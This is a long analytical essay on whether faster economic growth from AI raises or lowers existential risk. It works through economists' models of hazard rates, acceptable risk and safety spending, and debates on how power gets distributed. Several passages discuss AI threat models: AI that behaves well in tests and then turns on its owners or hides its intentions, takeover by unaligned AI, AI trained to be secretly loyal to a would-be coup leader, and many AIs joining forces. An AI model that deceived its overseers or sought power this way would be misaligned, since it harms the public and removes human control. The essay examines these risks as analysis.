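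Whether people use the option depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value to them. If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption improves life by the same amount. If γ is above 1, each doubling adds less than the one before, and no amount of wealth can improve life beyond a certain limit. Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that even with the best policy, civilization has a chance of lasting indefinitely only if γ is above 1. They use 1.5, which they consider a central estimate from macroeconomics.

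The hazard rate in this model first rises and then falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this pattern an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after the curve some economists use to describe pollution, which rises as a country industrializes and falls once the country is rich enough to clean up. The pattern offers an economic explanation for the idea that humanity is living through a "time of perils", in which it is advanced enough to destroy itself but not yet rich enough to pay much for safety.

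In their simulation, technology grows by 2% a year. The hazard rate is now about 0.1%, rises for another 25 years or so and then slowly declines. The chance of surviving indefinitely from today is about 65%. A sudden leap that put technology ten years ahead of schedule would remove ten years' worth of risk:

∫₀¹⁰ 0.001 × e^(0.02t) dt = 0.011

Ten years of progress would raise the chance of survival by only about 0.7 percentage points. Cutting the hazard rate by a tenth at every date, with no change in growth, would raise it by nearly three percentage points.

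Expecting growth can also reduce the risk of catastrophe before the growth happens. If people expect to be much richer soon, they value the future more, which gives them a reason to adopt stricter safety policies now.

### When new technology is the danger

Transition risk comes from taking a particular technological step, such as creating a new virus in a laboratory or switching on an AI that nobody fully understands. The philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, where each ball is a technology that might destroy civilization. If every invention carries the same risk, inventing faster would bring a disaster forward without making it more likely to happen eventually.

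Trammell and Aschenbrenner's third model makes the hazard rate proportional to the speed of progress raised to the power ζ. With ζ = 0, speed has no effect on the risk per year, as with state risk. With ζ = 1, each step carries the same risk at any speed. With ζ above 1, faster progress makes each step more dangerous, perhaps because people don't have time to learn from one experiment before starting the next. The table applies this model to the two doublings from before, assuming no safety policy.

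| Doubling time | Fixed risk per year (ζ = 0) | Fixed risk per step (ζ = 1) | Risk per step rises with speed (ζ = 2) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 23 years | 4.5% | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| 5 years | 1.0% | 4.5% | 19% |
| 1 year | 0.2% | 4.5% | 65% |

If all risk were of this sort, stopping altogether would be safest at any ζ above zero, because nobody would take the remaining steps. But if the world keeps going, a slower pace reduces the total risk only when ζ is above 1.

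A good safety policy makes speed less harmful, because people take more precautions when they see the hazard rate rising. Once a society has begun to give up consumption for safety, a brief acceleration raises total risk only if ζ is above 1 + β/(γ − 1), which is 5 with the values of β and γ used above. Trammell and Aschenbrenner warn against taking much reassurance from this, because their formula treats precautions as if one purchase covered every experiment under way. That is reasonable for monitoring wastewater for new diseases, but not for protective equipment, which each laboratory needs separately. Also, the threshold is still 1 until the society starts making sacrifices, which takes another 25 years in their simulation.

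In the newest version of their paper, from December 2025, Trammell and Aschenbrenner now combine the two sources of danger and conclude that the growth rate that minimizes total risk "is typically positive and may easily be high". According to a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a commentary for business readers, faster growth reduces state risk but can increase transition risk, so the safest rate may be finite. The safest rate is never zero as long as there is any state risk.

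A simple example shows what the safest rate depends on. Suppose existing technology carries a hazard of 0.1% a year and new steps add a risk with ζ = 2. If D is the doubling time, the cumulative risk over two doublings is

2 × (0.001 × D + k / D)

Here k measures how dangerous new steps are. If new steps add 0.01% a year to the risk of catastrophe at today's 23-year doubling time, k is about 0.053. The total risk is then 4.9% at a 23-year doubling time, 2.9% at seven years and 10% at one year. The safest doubling time is close to seven years. If new steps instead add 0.1% a year at today's pace, as much as existing technology does, the safest doubling time is 23 years. If they add 0.4%, it is 46 years.

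People who accept the same equation could therefore want faster growth if they worry mostly about nuclear arsenals, or slower growth if they worry mostly about untested AI. 2PM draws a much simpler lesson, calling the urge to slow down "structurally misguided". The model supports that conclusion only if most of the danger comes from existing technology, or if hurrying adds little risk to new steps.

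### How far can anyone trust these results?

The Kuznets curve in the simulation spans centuries. After its peak, the hazard rate eventually falls by only 0.4% a year, so it takes about 170 years to halve, and more than half of the total risk comes more than a century from now. The ten-year leap improves the odds of long-run survival, but it also raises the chance of catastrophe in the next 25 years from about 3.2% to 3.7%, because the world reaches the peak sooner. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that concern for the short term can be a reason to slow technology down. Many people who fear AI expect most of the danger within decades.

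A model that runs for centuries also has to assume a lot about people who aren't born yet. A hundred years after the peak, the simulated society is giving up roughly 70% of what it could consume for safety, which an extremely rich society might do. The model also assumes that the exponents α and β stay constant, though there is no obvious reason why safety measures against engineered viruses should work as well, per dollar, as those against whatever comes after them.

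In Aschenbrenner's original 2020 paper, risk increased with the amount that people produced and consumed. The philosopher David Thorstad objected that new technology probably drives the most worrying risks, according to *Summary*, a forum post about his work. If so, a richer society's willingness to consume less does not clearly make it safer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's later model ties the hazard rate directly to technology, and they believe this answers Thorstad's criticism. Their answer assumes that giving up consumption can offset any technological danger, which is roughly what a sceptic would want them to show.

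In *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth*, a forum discussion of Aschenbrenner's case for faster growth, one participant suggests that the result breaks down if the peak in risk is very high, as it might be with advanced AI. This is mistaken for pure state risk, because a higher peak means there is more to gain from spending less time on it. But a high peak does make it more important to know whether protection will be ready. The participant also points out that people can raise safety spending without changing growth, which lowers the risk curve instead of compressing it in time. Trammell and Aschenbrenner would probably agree, since they favor well-targeted risk reduction that does little to slow general progress.

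The assumption of sensible policy is harder to defend. In the second model, a planner spends on safety until another dollar would do more good as consumption. Real governments may spend far less than that. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that in 2020 the world spent about $100 million a year specifically on reducing existential risk, or roughly 0.0001% of world output. They think this figure greatly understates the effort, because it leaves out the cost of regulation and of safety work that people do for other reasons. But they accept that bad enough policy could reverse their result.

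They also say that their paper is not an argument against regulating dangerous technology. Growth makes people safer in their model largely because it brings severe regulation sooner. Anyone who cites the model to support fast growth with light regulation leaves out one of the main reasons fast growth is safe in it.

### How much risk is growth worth?

Even if faster growth is dangerous, people might reasonably accept some danger in return for its benefits. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how large a risk of extinction they should accept. He measures well-being with a standard formula:

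u(c) = ū + c^(1 − γ) / (1 − γ)  if γ > 1

u(c) = ū + log c  if γ = 1

Here c is consumption per person and γ is defined as before. Being dead counts as zero, and the constant ū makes being alive better than being dead. Jones chooses ū to match how Americans seem to value their lives. A year of life is worth about $250,000 to them, and they consume about $40,000 a year, so he values a year of life at six times annual consumption.

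With γ = 2 and today's consumption set to 1, the formula becomes u = 7 − 1/c. Well-being is 6 today, and infinite consumption would raise it only to 7. That gain justifies only a small risk of dropping to zero.

In Jones's first exercise, AI raises growth to 10% a year, and each year of using it carries a 1% risk of extinction. With γ = 1, the best plan is to use it for 40 years, which has a one-in-three chance of killing everyone and makes them 55 times richer if they survive. With γ = 2, the best plan is to stop after four and a half years, at a total risk of 4%. If the annual risk is 2% instead, nobody should use the AI at all, even with γ = 1. Jones says he made up the 1% and 2% figures, but he shows that a small change in either the risk or γ can greatly change how long the AI should be used.

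His second exercise assumes a one-time risk of extinction at the start, and the table gives the largest such risk worth taking. In the columns with longer lives, AI also cuts the death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year, which raises life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and longer lives | Infinite consumption and longer lives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
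| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 27% | 27% |

At γ = 1.5, the value that Trammell and Aschenbrenner use, Jones's formula gives a cut-off of about 10% for an AI whose only benefit is 10% growth.

For γ of 2 or more, even very fast growth justifies very little risk. Longer life justifies far more, because it doesn't lose its value as people get richer. Doubling everyone's life expectancy would be a remarkable achievement for AI, though, and the large cut-offs apply only if that gain depends on AI. If ordinary medical research would deliver the same gain a few decades later, taking the risk looks much worse.

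Giving more weight to the future can lower or raise the acceptable risk. If AI only brings infinite wealth, a lower discount rate cuts the acceptable risk at γ = 2 from 7.1% to 3.1%, because the future that could be lost counts for more. If AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises to 91%. This figure is so high because the model holds the birth rate constant, so lower mortality makes the population grow faster forever. In a simpler example with a fixed number of births, Jones still gets a limit of 50%.

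Jones's planner treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Many people think the chance of extinction is much worse, and Jones notes that they would accept less risk than the table suggests. The poor and the rich would also disagree about the same gamble, because extra income is worth more to people who have little.

These calculations have little to do with speed, because Jones ties the risk to the use of AI, not to how fast anyone develops it. He mentions that it may be best to delay AI while safety research reduces the danger, but he doesn't model this. Houlden's extension of *The AI Dilemma* adds the option to pause. Houlden later found an error in the code, and in his 2025 correction he reports that the best policy does include a pause in some cases.

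### How much is safety worth?

In a later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that someone will build advanced AI and asks what people should pay to make it safer. Jones starts from the pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of GDP in response to Covid-19, which had a death rate of around 0.3%. American agencies value a life at roughly $10 million, so avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than the GDP per person of about $85,000.

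How much to spend also depends on what the money can achieve. Jones derives the rule

s / (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

where s is the share of income that goes to safety. Effectiveness means the percentage fall in risk when spending rises by 1%. With an effectiveness of 0.01, a risk of 1% and a remaining life worth 180 years of consumption, the right-hand side is 1.8%, so people should spend just under 2% of their income on safety.

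His full model gives a higher answer. In the baseline case, the risk of extinction over the next decade is 1%. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. The best plan is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which would reduce the risk to about 0.67%. If the initial risk is 0.5%, the best share falls to 8.3%. Jones also ran the model many times with randomly chosen settings, and the best share averaged more than 8%. None of these figures counts the welfare of future generations.

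The least certain input is how much spending would reduce the risk. Nobody has tried to spend even 1% of GDP on AI safety, and it isn't clear that there are enough researchers or good ideas to use so much money. Jones finds that the best amount to spend is at least 1% of GDP in most of his cases, but it can be zero if the risk is low and spending barely reduces it. In an article from the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026), he says he can't give the exact number but that it is "way bigger than anything we're spending now".

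Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach a similar conclusion by comparing scenarios. They assume AI that does every economically valuable task better than people. In their best scenario, its goals match human interests and the economy grows about as fast as computing hardware, which they put at 20% to 30% a year. At that rate, the economy doubles every 2.6 to 3.8 years. In the bad scenarios, AI with other goals takes control. It may kill everyone at once, or people may live alongside it for a long time until an accident happens or the AI gains a new ability and acts on it.

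In the delayed scenarios, years of rapid growth after a takeover would not show that the danger had passed. Growiec and Prettner find that a planner acting for humanity would pay a great deal to reduce the risk of extinction. If nobody could reduce the risk to zero, the planner might prefer not to build such AI at all. As in Jones's work, this conclusion can change if well-being has no ceiling, because the gains from success can then outweigh the loss, but the planner would still pay a lot for safety.

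Growiec and Prettner expect an AI takeover of some kind once the technology exists, partly because firms that keep slow human decision-makers will lose to firms that don't. Readers who doubt this will find their results less alarming. But even a fairly small risk can outweigh the gains from faster growth. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which the median estimate of existential risk from AI was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. By his figures with γ = 2, that risk is too high to accept for 10% growth alone, but acceptable if AI also doubles human lifespans.

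### The missing rivals

Nearly all these calculations describe a single planner who weighs the benefits of technology against its dangers and decides for everyone. *modifying jones ai dilemma model*, an essay that builds on Jones's work, calls the assumption that society can decide collectively about AI "a big if!".

Rivalry in particular weakens the link between wealth and safety. In *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a forum discussion of an early draft of Aschenbrenner's paper, the researcher Carl Shulman objects that countries build dangerous weapons because they fear losing a war, and that they can be just as afraid when they are rich. A planner with plenty of consumption gives some of it up for safety, but a government that fears invasion may spend what it gives up on technology that threatens everyone.

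Growiec and Prettner consider a world with several competing AIs. They expect one AI to eventually dominate the others, and think people would do badly even if no AI dominated. But they leave out deliberate misuse of AI by people, which they say would increase the total risk.

Aschenbrenner worries that an authoritarian government could gain control through superintelligent AI, according to the blog post *AI acceleration*. His paper with Trammell defines existential catastrophe broadly enough to include a permanent tyranny as bad as extinction. But the paper's hazard rate depends only on how much technology the world has, how fast it gets more, and how much consumption it gives up for safety. The formula would give the same hazard rate whether one country owned all the advanced technology or a hundred countries shared it.

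## Does the distribution of power matter more than the rate of growth?

Hanson doesn't expect an economy that doubles every few months to be a disaster. He would worry if one small actor grew so fast that it became more powerful than everyone else combined. If he is right, a very fast-growing world could be fairly safe as long as no part of it got far ahead of the rest.

### Why Hanson isn't worried about speed

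In *AI risk again*, Hanson starts from organizations that people already find hard to control. The leaders of companies, charities and governments take some benefits for themselves, which economists call rents, at the expense of owners, customers or citizens. Large organizations are already "super-intelligences" compared with any one person, yet competition between them keeps the rents tolerable.

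AI ventures would probably be harder to control, because they would be faster and more capable than their human owners and culturally more distant from them. Hanson thinks people could live with rents two or four times as high. If rents rose from 10% of output to 40%, people's share would fall from 90% to 60%, but an economy that doubled every three months would make up the loss in under eight weeks. Ventures would occasionally escape their owners' control, much as armies sometimes overthrow governments. If each venture were only a small part of the economy, humanity as a whole would still do fine.

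The people he disagrees with fear what they call "foom", in which a single AI venture makes one extremely powerful discovery and quickly grows from a tiny part of the world economy to become more powerful than the rest combined. A venture that starts with a millionth of world output has to double about 20 more times than everyone else to match their combined output. To do that within a year, it would have to double every 18 days.

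Hanson lists other things that would have to go wrong. The venture would have to stop everyone else from using its discovery and stay well organized at an enormous size. Its AI would need plans and goals of its own. The AI would also have to turn against its owners after behaving well in earlier tests, and either grow too fast for them to react or hide its intentions.

He accepts that all this could happen but thinks people greatly overestimate its probability. Farming and industry were among the biggest innovations in history, and each changed large parts of the world together. He also expects the next transition to take about a decade, which would leave plenty of time for ordinary testing to reveal problems.

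### Shapira's reply

Liron Shapira, who hosts a podcast of debates about AI risk, objects in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* that Hanson assumes what is in dispute. Hanson describes a world in which superhuman AI exists and people are still alive. Shapira says his main fears must already have proved wrong if anyone gets to study such a world. He fears what the first vastly superhuman AI would do. He thinks it could build a productive economy of its own from scratch, so it wouldn't matter how many competitors it had or whether they traded with it.

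Shapira also doubts that we can learn much about this from past growth. Someone who wanted to know whether a 100-megaton bomb on New York would cause human extinction would study blast and fallout, not the length of earlier economic transitions. He thinks people should likewise reason about AI from how such a system would work.

One commenter, apparently Hanson, pointed out that an AI becomes far more intelligent than its rivals only after it has exploded in power, so its intelligence can't explain why the owners failed to notice the early stages. Another commenter answered that the owners might miss those stages without being outwitted. At the time, developers had no good measure of which capabilities were dangerous, and nothing that would automatically stop a training run when an AI acquired them.

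Hanson's point about the early stages is good, but those stages protect people only if someone is watching and willing to stop. His argument about small ventures also depends on their failures being independent. A thousand companies running copies of the same AI could all lose control of it for the same reason in the same week, even if none of them is large.

### How long it takes to outgrow everyone

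Take an actor that produces a share s of world output. To produce as much as everyone else combined, it has to complete

log₂((1 − s) / s)

more doublings than they do. With 25% of output, it starts out a third as large as the rest of the world, so it needs log₂ 3, or about 1.6 extra doublings. If its output doubles every D₁ years and everyone else's doubles every D₂ years, then

years to reach half = log₂((1 − s) / s) / (1/D₁ − 1/D₂)

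Growth of 5% a year means a doubling time of 14.2 years, and growth of 2% means 35 years. So an actor that starts with 25% and grows at 5% while the rest of the world grows at 2% reaches half after

1.585 / (1/14.2 − 1/35) = 38 years

| Starting share | Extra doublings needed | 5% growth against 2% | Doubling yearly against every two years | Doubling monthly against yearly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
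| 25% | 1.6 | 38 years | 3.2 years | under 2 months |
| 10% | 3.2 | 76 years | 6.3 years | 3.5 months |
| 1% | 6.6 | 159 years | 13 years | 7 months |
| 0.1% | 10 | 238 years | 20 years | 11 months |

The arithmetic supports Hanson on this point. If everyone's output grows equally fast, the actor never reaches half of total output, whether the doubling time is 23 years or three months.

Faster growth does give everyone else less time to respond. An actor that starts with 25% of world output doubles its own output about three times on the way to half, whether it grows 5% a year or doubles yearly, but this takes 38 years in the first case and three in the second. In 1974, the American government sued to break up the telephone company AT&T, and the breakup took effect a little over nine years later. In nine years, a company that doubled yearly while the rest of the world doubled every two years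 would go from 1% of world output to about 19%.

The formula assumes that the gap in growth rates lasts, which Hanson doubts. Small parts of the world have seldom grown much faster than the whole for long, because they depend on trade with the rest of the world, which also picks up their methods. Shapira answers that "the whole" has only ever included those useful to it. He fears that people could be left out as horses were. Horses did much of the world's work in 1900, and the economy has since grown enormously without them.

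### What a head start is worth

Suppose two economies follow the same growth path, but one is L years ahead. If both double every D years, the leader is 2^(L/D) times as large as the other. A one-year lead makes the leader 3% larger at today's doubling time, and twice as large if both economies double every year.

| Doubling time | Six months ahead | One year ahead | Three years ahead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
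| 23 years | 1.5% larger | 3% larger | 9% larger |
| 5 years | 7% larger | 15% larger | 52% larger |
| 1 year | 41% larger | 2 times as large | 8 times as large |
| 3 months | 4 times as large | 16 times as large | 4,096 times as large |

The gap opens while growth is speeding up because the leader reaches each faster rate first, so it is growing faster than the others. This is consistent with the earlier result that shares stay the same when everyone grows equally fast. The hyperbolic economy in the first section has size 1 in year 0, size 2 in year 100 and size 32 shortly before year 194. If a second economy follows the same path ten years later, the first is 5% larger in year 0, 10% larger in year 100 and 160% larger when it reaches size 32.

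Such gaps could give one actor a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to impose its will on all the others. Sotala (2016), in *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff (part 1)*, quotes Bostrom's definition of it as advantages "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". People usually associate the idea with a "hard takeoff", in which an AI becomes superhuman relatively quickly and nobody can control it any longer.

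The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argued in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019) that gradual progress could have the same result. He thinks that at several points in the last 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the world as it had been 30 years earlier. For example, iron-hulled steamships had made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. If AI makes progress 10 times faster than in the industrial revolution, a three-year lead should be worth as much as a 30-year lead was then. If it makes progress 100 times faster, a lead of about four months should be enough. He put the chance that a single AI project would gain a decisive strategic advantage at 30% or more.

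The comparison across 30 years is weaker than it looks. Germany in 1939 depended on imports of fuel and materials that nobody in 1910 was ready to supply, so its army might soon have stopped moving. Kokotajlo found a more serious problem with his main argument, which assumed that a lead measured in years would persist as growth accelerated. He withdrew the argument in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*.

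Suppose a leader has 100 secret ideas and its rivals discover 100 ideas a year. The leader is then a year ahead. If public research makes everyone ten times faster, the rivals will find the same 100 ideas in about five weeks, and the leader will need 1,000 secrets to stay a year ahead. The table above assumes that a lead lasts just as long when growth speeds up, an assumption Kokotajlo gave up. An economy that doubles every year would be twice as large as one a year behind it, but by the time growth is that fast, its rivals might be only five weeks behind.

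A lead therefore grows mainly when the leader makes much of the progress itself and keeps the results secret. Kokotajlo still guesses that one corporation could gain a decisive advantage if it did 30% of the strategically important research at the start of a takeoff that lasted several years. Christiano agreed that a major country might pull far enough ahead to win a war easily, but he doubted that a company could. Kokotajlo answers that a company wouldn't have to fight the American government, because it might use its technology in lobbying and political campaigns to gain control of the government.

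### Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?

Forethought, a research institute that studies how the world might handle advanced AI, points out in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) that a country could gain a decisive strategic advantage by outgrowing everyone else economically, without attacking anybody or breaking any international rule.

Suppose one country's economy is 50% larger than another's and both grow by 3% a year. The larger country is then about 14 years ahead. If AI restores the feedback loop between output and growth, growth may keep speeding up. Once output doubles every two years, a 14-year lead amounts to seven doublings, so the leader's economy is 128 times as large as the other's and produces more than 99% of their combined output.

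That example treats the two countries as separate economies. When countries trade, the size of the whole trading bloc determines how fast they grow. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so if it tried to grow alone, the countries that produce the rest could form a bloc and outgrow it. To outgrow the rest of the world, a country therefore needs more than half of world output, either alone or with allies. The United States and its allies already produce more than half.

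Breaking off trade would also be expensive. No country can make advanced computer chips alone, because the necessary machines, materials and skills come from many places. But if a break in trade cut every country's output by two thirds, each country's share of world output would stay the same, and an economy that doubled yearly would recover in about 19 months. A government that wanted to dominate the world might consider that a small loss.

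Forethought considers the spread of technology a much more serious objection. The leading country has to invent things that others can copy, and its own companies have good reasons to help them. An American AI company would make a lot of money by showing German workers how to build better robots in existing factories. Most of the world's workers and factories are outside the United States, so much of the new production might be too, and foreign governments could tax it. To stop this, the American government would have to forbid sales that its companies badly wanted to make.

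The speed of copying depends on who does it. Kokotajlo expects leaks and spying to speed up very little, because people in ordinary institutions would still be doing them. If lagging countries have only human engineers, they may need months to take apart a new machine and understand it, and it may be out of date by the time they finish. But if they have good AI of their own, or can rent the leader's, they could copy much faster. Access to AI would then do more than slower growth in the leading country to keep shares even.

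Any bloc also faces a problem of trust among its members. If 51 of 100 equal partners can break away and outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. Partners who foresee this may refuse to join the first breakaway. A single country is less exposed to this problem, since its government can stop one region from outgrowing the others.

Forethought tentatively concludes that the leading AI country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a large and well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. Most likely, this would involve the United States and its allies extending their current export controls on AI chips to outgrow authoritarian countries. The leader could then make its position permanent by claiming resources in space. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth, and the leader could collect some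 of the rest. Even if each country took space resources only in proportion to its economy, a country with 90% of world output at that time would keep its 90% share.

A single company would find it much harder. In Forethought's example, a company with a monopoly on the best AI acquires $1 trillion of factories and machines, and the rest of the world has about $400 trillion. The company has nine months before a rival catches up. If its capital doubles every month, it ends with $512 trillion. Forethought expects yearly doubling soon after AI can do all human work, and at that rate the same growth would take nine years. Forethought judged that the company probably wouldn't succeed, though it later added that very fast progress in AI software might make monthly doubling more plausible.

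### Britain's share of world output

The industrial revolution is the natural historical test, because one country, Britain, led in the most important technology of its time. Forethought notes that Britain's share of world output rose from 1% in 1500 to 8% in 1900, and that a similar gain would take the United States above 70%. Maddison's figures show when the rise happened.

| Year | Britain | United States | India |
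| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1500 | 1.1% | 0.3% | 24% |
| 1700 | 2.9% | 0.1% | 24% |
| 1820 | 5.2% | 1.8% | 16% |
| 1870 | 9.0% | 8.9% | 12% |
| 1913 | 8.2% | 19% | 7.5% |
| 1950 | 6.5% | 27% | 4.2% |

A good part of the eightfold rise in Britain's share of world output came before 1700, before anyone had built a useful steam engine. From 1700 to 1870, its share only tripled. If the United States outgrew the rest of the world by the same factor, its share would rise from 25% to just over half, which is barely enough for the argument to work. A country that starts at 20%, as China roughly does, would end up with less than half.

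Between 1820 and 1870, Britain's economy grew by 2% a year and the rest of the world's by 0.9%. If those rates had continued, Britain would have accounted for half of world output in about 2066. Instead, other countries adopted British methods, and Britain's share began to fall. By 1913, the United States and Germany both had larger economies than Britain.

Britain tried to keep its technology at home by banning skilled workers from emigrating until 1824 and restricting exports of machinery until 1843. Kokotajlo points out that spies and entrepreneurs got designs and expertise out anyway. Samuel Slater, who had trained in an English cotton mill, left for America in 1789 and built spinning machines there from memory. Kokotajlo thinks an AI company would leak far less than a whole economy did, because it has fewer people to watch and would have to keep its secrets for years rather than decades.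 That seems right for AI training methods, but less convincing for robots and other products, which customers can take apart.

Britain never came close to outgrowing the world, but it still gained a great deal of power over other people. In 1820, India's economy was three times the size of Britain's, yet Britain's East India Company controlled most of the country. By 1913, Britain ruled about a quarter of the world's population while producing 8% of world output. Any test based on whether one actor produces half of the world's output would have missed this.

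Other powerful countries were the main obstacle to further British expansion. Kokotajlo argues that any of the great powers of 1910 could have taken over Africa, Asia and South America if the others had not resisted. The balance between these powers prevented any one of them from ruling the world, but it did little for the people they divided up among themselves. This is a serious weakness in the idea that the world is safe as long as nobody has a majority.

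Nuclear weapons now make it harder to turn wealth into control. Rodriguez summarizes an interview in which two researchers on AI and nuclear deterrence say a country could almost never be confident of disarming a nuclear rival. The attacker can't rehearse a first strike against the real target, and AI doesn't help a missile reach a command bunker 700 metres underground. Even destroying 95% of a 600-warhead arsenal would leave 30 warheads. An attack on the computer networks that connect leaders to their weapons seems more plausible. Still, a poorer country with a secure arsenal can refuse demands from a much richer one, but most countries have no such arsenal.

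### Taking power without outgrowing anyone

A small group can also take control of an economy that somebody else built. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) warns that very capable AI could make this much easier. Its summary explains that even dictators now need other people. Soldiers and civil servants can refuse to cooperate, but a ruler who replaced them with obedient AI would no longer face that risk.

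Davidson and his co-authors also describe AI systems with secret loyalties. The head of an AI company might have its systems train each new generation to be secretly loyal to him, then sell those systems to the army and the government. A third danger is that a few officials get sole access to AI that is better than any person at planning, persuasion, hacking or designing weapons. They think the most likely plotters are the leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officers, and that a coup could succeed even in an established democracy.

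A successful coup in a country with 25% of world output would put all of that output under the control of a few people within days. Neither the country's growth rate nor its share of world output would have to change. Rapid AI progress could make a coup easier by widening the gap between the best AI and the AI everyone else has. But a group with a modest lead might also succeed if it controlled the AI systems the army used.

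#### When people's work stops mattering

Power could also shift without a coup. Rose Hadshar, in an interview with the careers organization 80,000 Hours, explains that the ability to work now gives nearly everyone something valuable that nobody can easily confiscate. If AI could do all the work, most people would lose that leverage. Rich people could also turn money into labor much faster than they can now, by paying for more computing power instead of finding, training and managing employees.

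Incomes could keep rising while labor's share of output fell. Labor now receives roughly 55% of world output. If labor income grew by 2% a year and total output grew by 30% a year, people would earn 22% more from their work after ten years, but labor's share would have fallen to about 0.5%.

Hadshar imagines a country that still holds elections after this has happened. Biased AI systems help the parties choose their candidates. Nobody has a job, so voters support whoever offers the best handouts, and many are happy because they are getting richer. Meanwhile, a small group decides foreign policy, investment and what most people hear about the world.

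Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, thinks elites might stop providing welfare. Advanced economies built welfare states partly to head off revolutions, and rulers had reason to educate people because they needed skilled workers and soldiers. AI and robots could end that dependence. Carvalho also worries that companies controlling most of the world's AI could punish a country by cutting off its access, much as workers can shut down a country with a general strike. He believes output might even shrink in such a world.

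Researchers use the term gradual disempowerment for a slow loss of human influence that nobody has to plan. A company might replace its managers with AI because the AI is cheaper, and a government might let AI draft its laws because the drafts are better. Each step may make sense, but people may end up unable to change course, even if no person or company has gained an unusual share of wealth or power. Kokotajlo imagines a more abrupt outcome, in which many powerful AI systems join forces and take over. Hanson's condition that every venture stays small would not prevent either outcome.

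One objection is that earlier machines also made their owners rich, yet workers in industrial countries gained political power. Hadshar accepts that today's AI, if it never improved, would cause only the kind of concentration that history has already seen. Her prediction depends on AI replacing nearly all human work. Even then, citizens would keep the legal right to vote, and they might use it to tax the owners of AI. Norway remained a democracy after it became rich from oil, though it already had strong institutions. In many other oil states, not depending on taxes seems to have helped rulers ignore their citizens.

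### The danger of spreading power widely

Giving everyone powerful AI might make power less concentrated, but some of what AI can do may be too dangerous for everyone to have. Carvalho notes that AI could help people develop new chemical and biological weapons. If so, each additional person who controls such an AI is another person who might use it to kill millions.

Suppose that each holder of a dangerous technology has a probability p of using it disastrously in a given year. If their decisions are independent, the chance that at least one of n holders does so is

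1 − (1 − p)^n

If each holder of a technology independently has a 0.01% chance of causing a disaster in a given year, the annual risk is 0.1% with ten holders, 9.5% with a thousand and more than 99.9% with a hundred thousand. A technology that seems very safe in the hands of ten responsible governments could be disastrous if every city had it. Wider access would also help defenders, for example by letting them design vaccines faster, so the real risk might rise more slowly. But a vaccine takes longer to make and distribute than a virus takes to spread.

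Davidson and colleagues propose a middle course, in which AI projects share their best systems with several parties and governments buy AI for critical uses from several independent suppliers. They also want projects to enforce rules against misuse and check their systems for secret loyalties. Going from one holder of the best systems to five or ten probably removes much of the danger of a coup, because others then have the means to resist. Going from ten to a hundred thousand adds less protection and far more risk of misuse.

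Companies could also let everyone use an AI but block dangerous requests. This spreads the economic benefits and limits the weapons problem, but it lets the companies decide what everyone else may do. A balance of power among a few companies or governments may not last, because they could form a cartel, fight a war, or race each other and neglect safety. No arrangement seems to remove all of these dangers, and how many should hold power depends on whether one considers terrorism or tyranny more likely.

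### How far rate and distribution can be separated

Power can become concentrated without fast growth. The elites Carvalho describes could gain power while output shrank, and the East India Company conquered much of India when the world economy took more than a century to double. Slowing growth would therefore not protect people from a ruler with an obedient army of machines.

It is harder to imagine very fast growth that leaves power as evenly spread as it is now. If growth speeds up, somebody will reach the fast phase first, and everyone else has to catch up before the gap becomes overwhelming. For a rival to stay within 50% of the leader's size, its delay can be at most

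log₂ 1.5 × D = 0.585 × D

where D is the doubling time. At today's 23 years, a country can be more than 13 years behind. If the economy doubles yearly it can be seven months behind, and if it doubles every three months, less than eight weeks.

Hanson's crowded, fast-growing world is therefore possible, but only if new methods spread within months or weeks. They might, if AI makes copying much faster and companies sell their best technology to anyone who pays. Secrecy would slow the spread. The Soviet Union had spies inside the American atomic bomb project and still needed four more years to build its own bomb.

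## Would growth figures show the danger in time?

If laggards in an economy that doubles every year have only about seven months to catch up, they need to notice early that growth is speeding up. Christiano expects growth figures to give a few years' warning before AI becomes overwhelmingly powerful. Kokotajlo thinks the decisive moment could easily come before that warning, and Yudkowsky expects the economy to look ordinary until everyone is dead.

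### A four-year doubling before a one-year doubling

In Christiano's slow takeoff, world output doubles over a four-year period that ends before the first one-year doubling starts. If the two periods could overlap, any one-year doubling would qualify unless output had shrunk over the previous three years, because output would also have at least doubled over the four years ending then. AI Impacts also quotes his companion prediction that output will double in eight years before it first doubles in two.

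Even in the "slow" scenario, the world economy would grow about twice as fast during the four-year doubling as Japan's did in its postwar boom.

Christiano expects this order mainly because he thinks someone will probably build very powerful AI before anyone builds incredibly powerful AI. The less powerful system might raise world growth to 50% a year instead of 100%, and he thinks the two are likely to be years apart. He also argues that if someone can raise a fortune to build a system that could take over the world, it would almost certainly have been worth raising half as much six months earlier to build one that could only radically transform the world, because its builders would have had six months of enormous profits.

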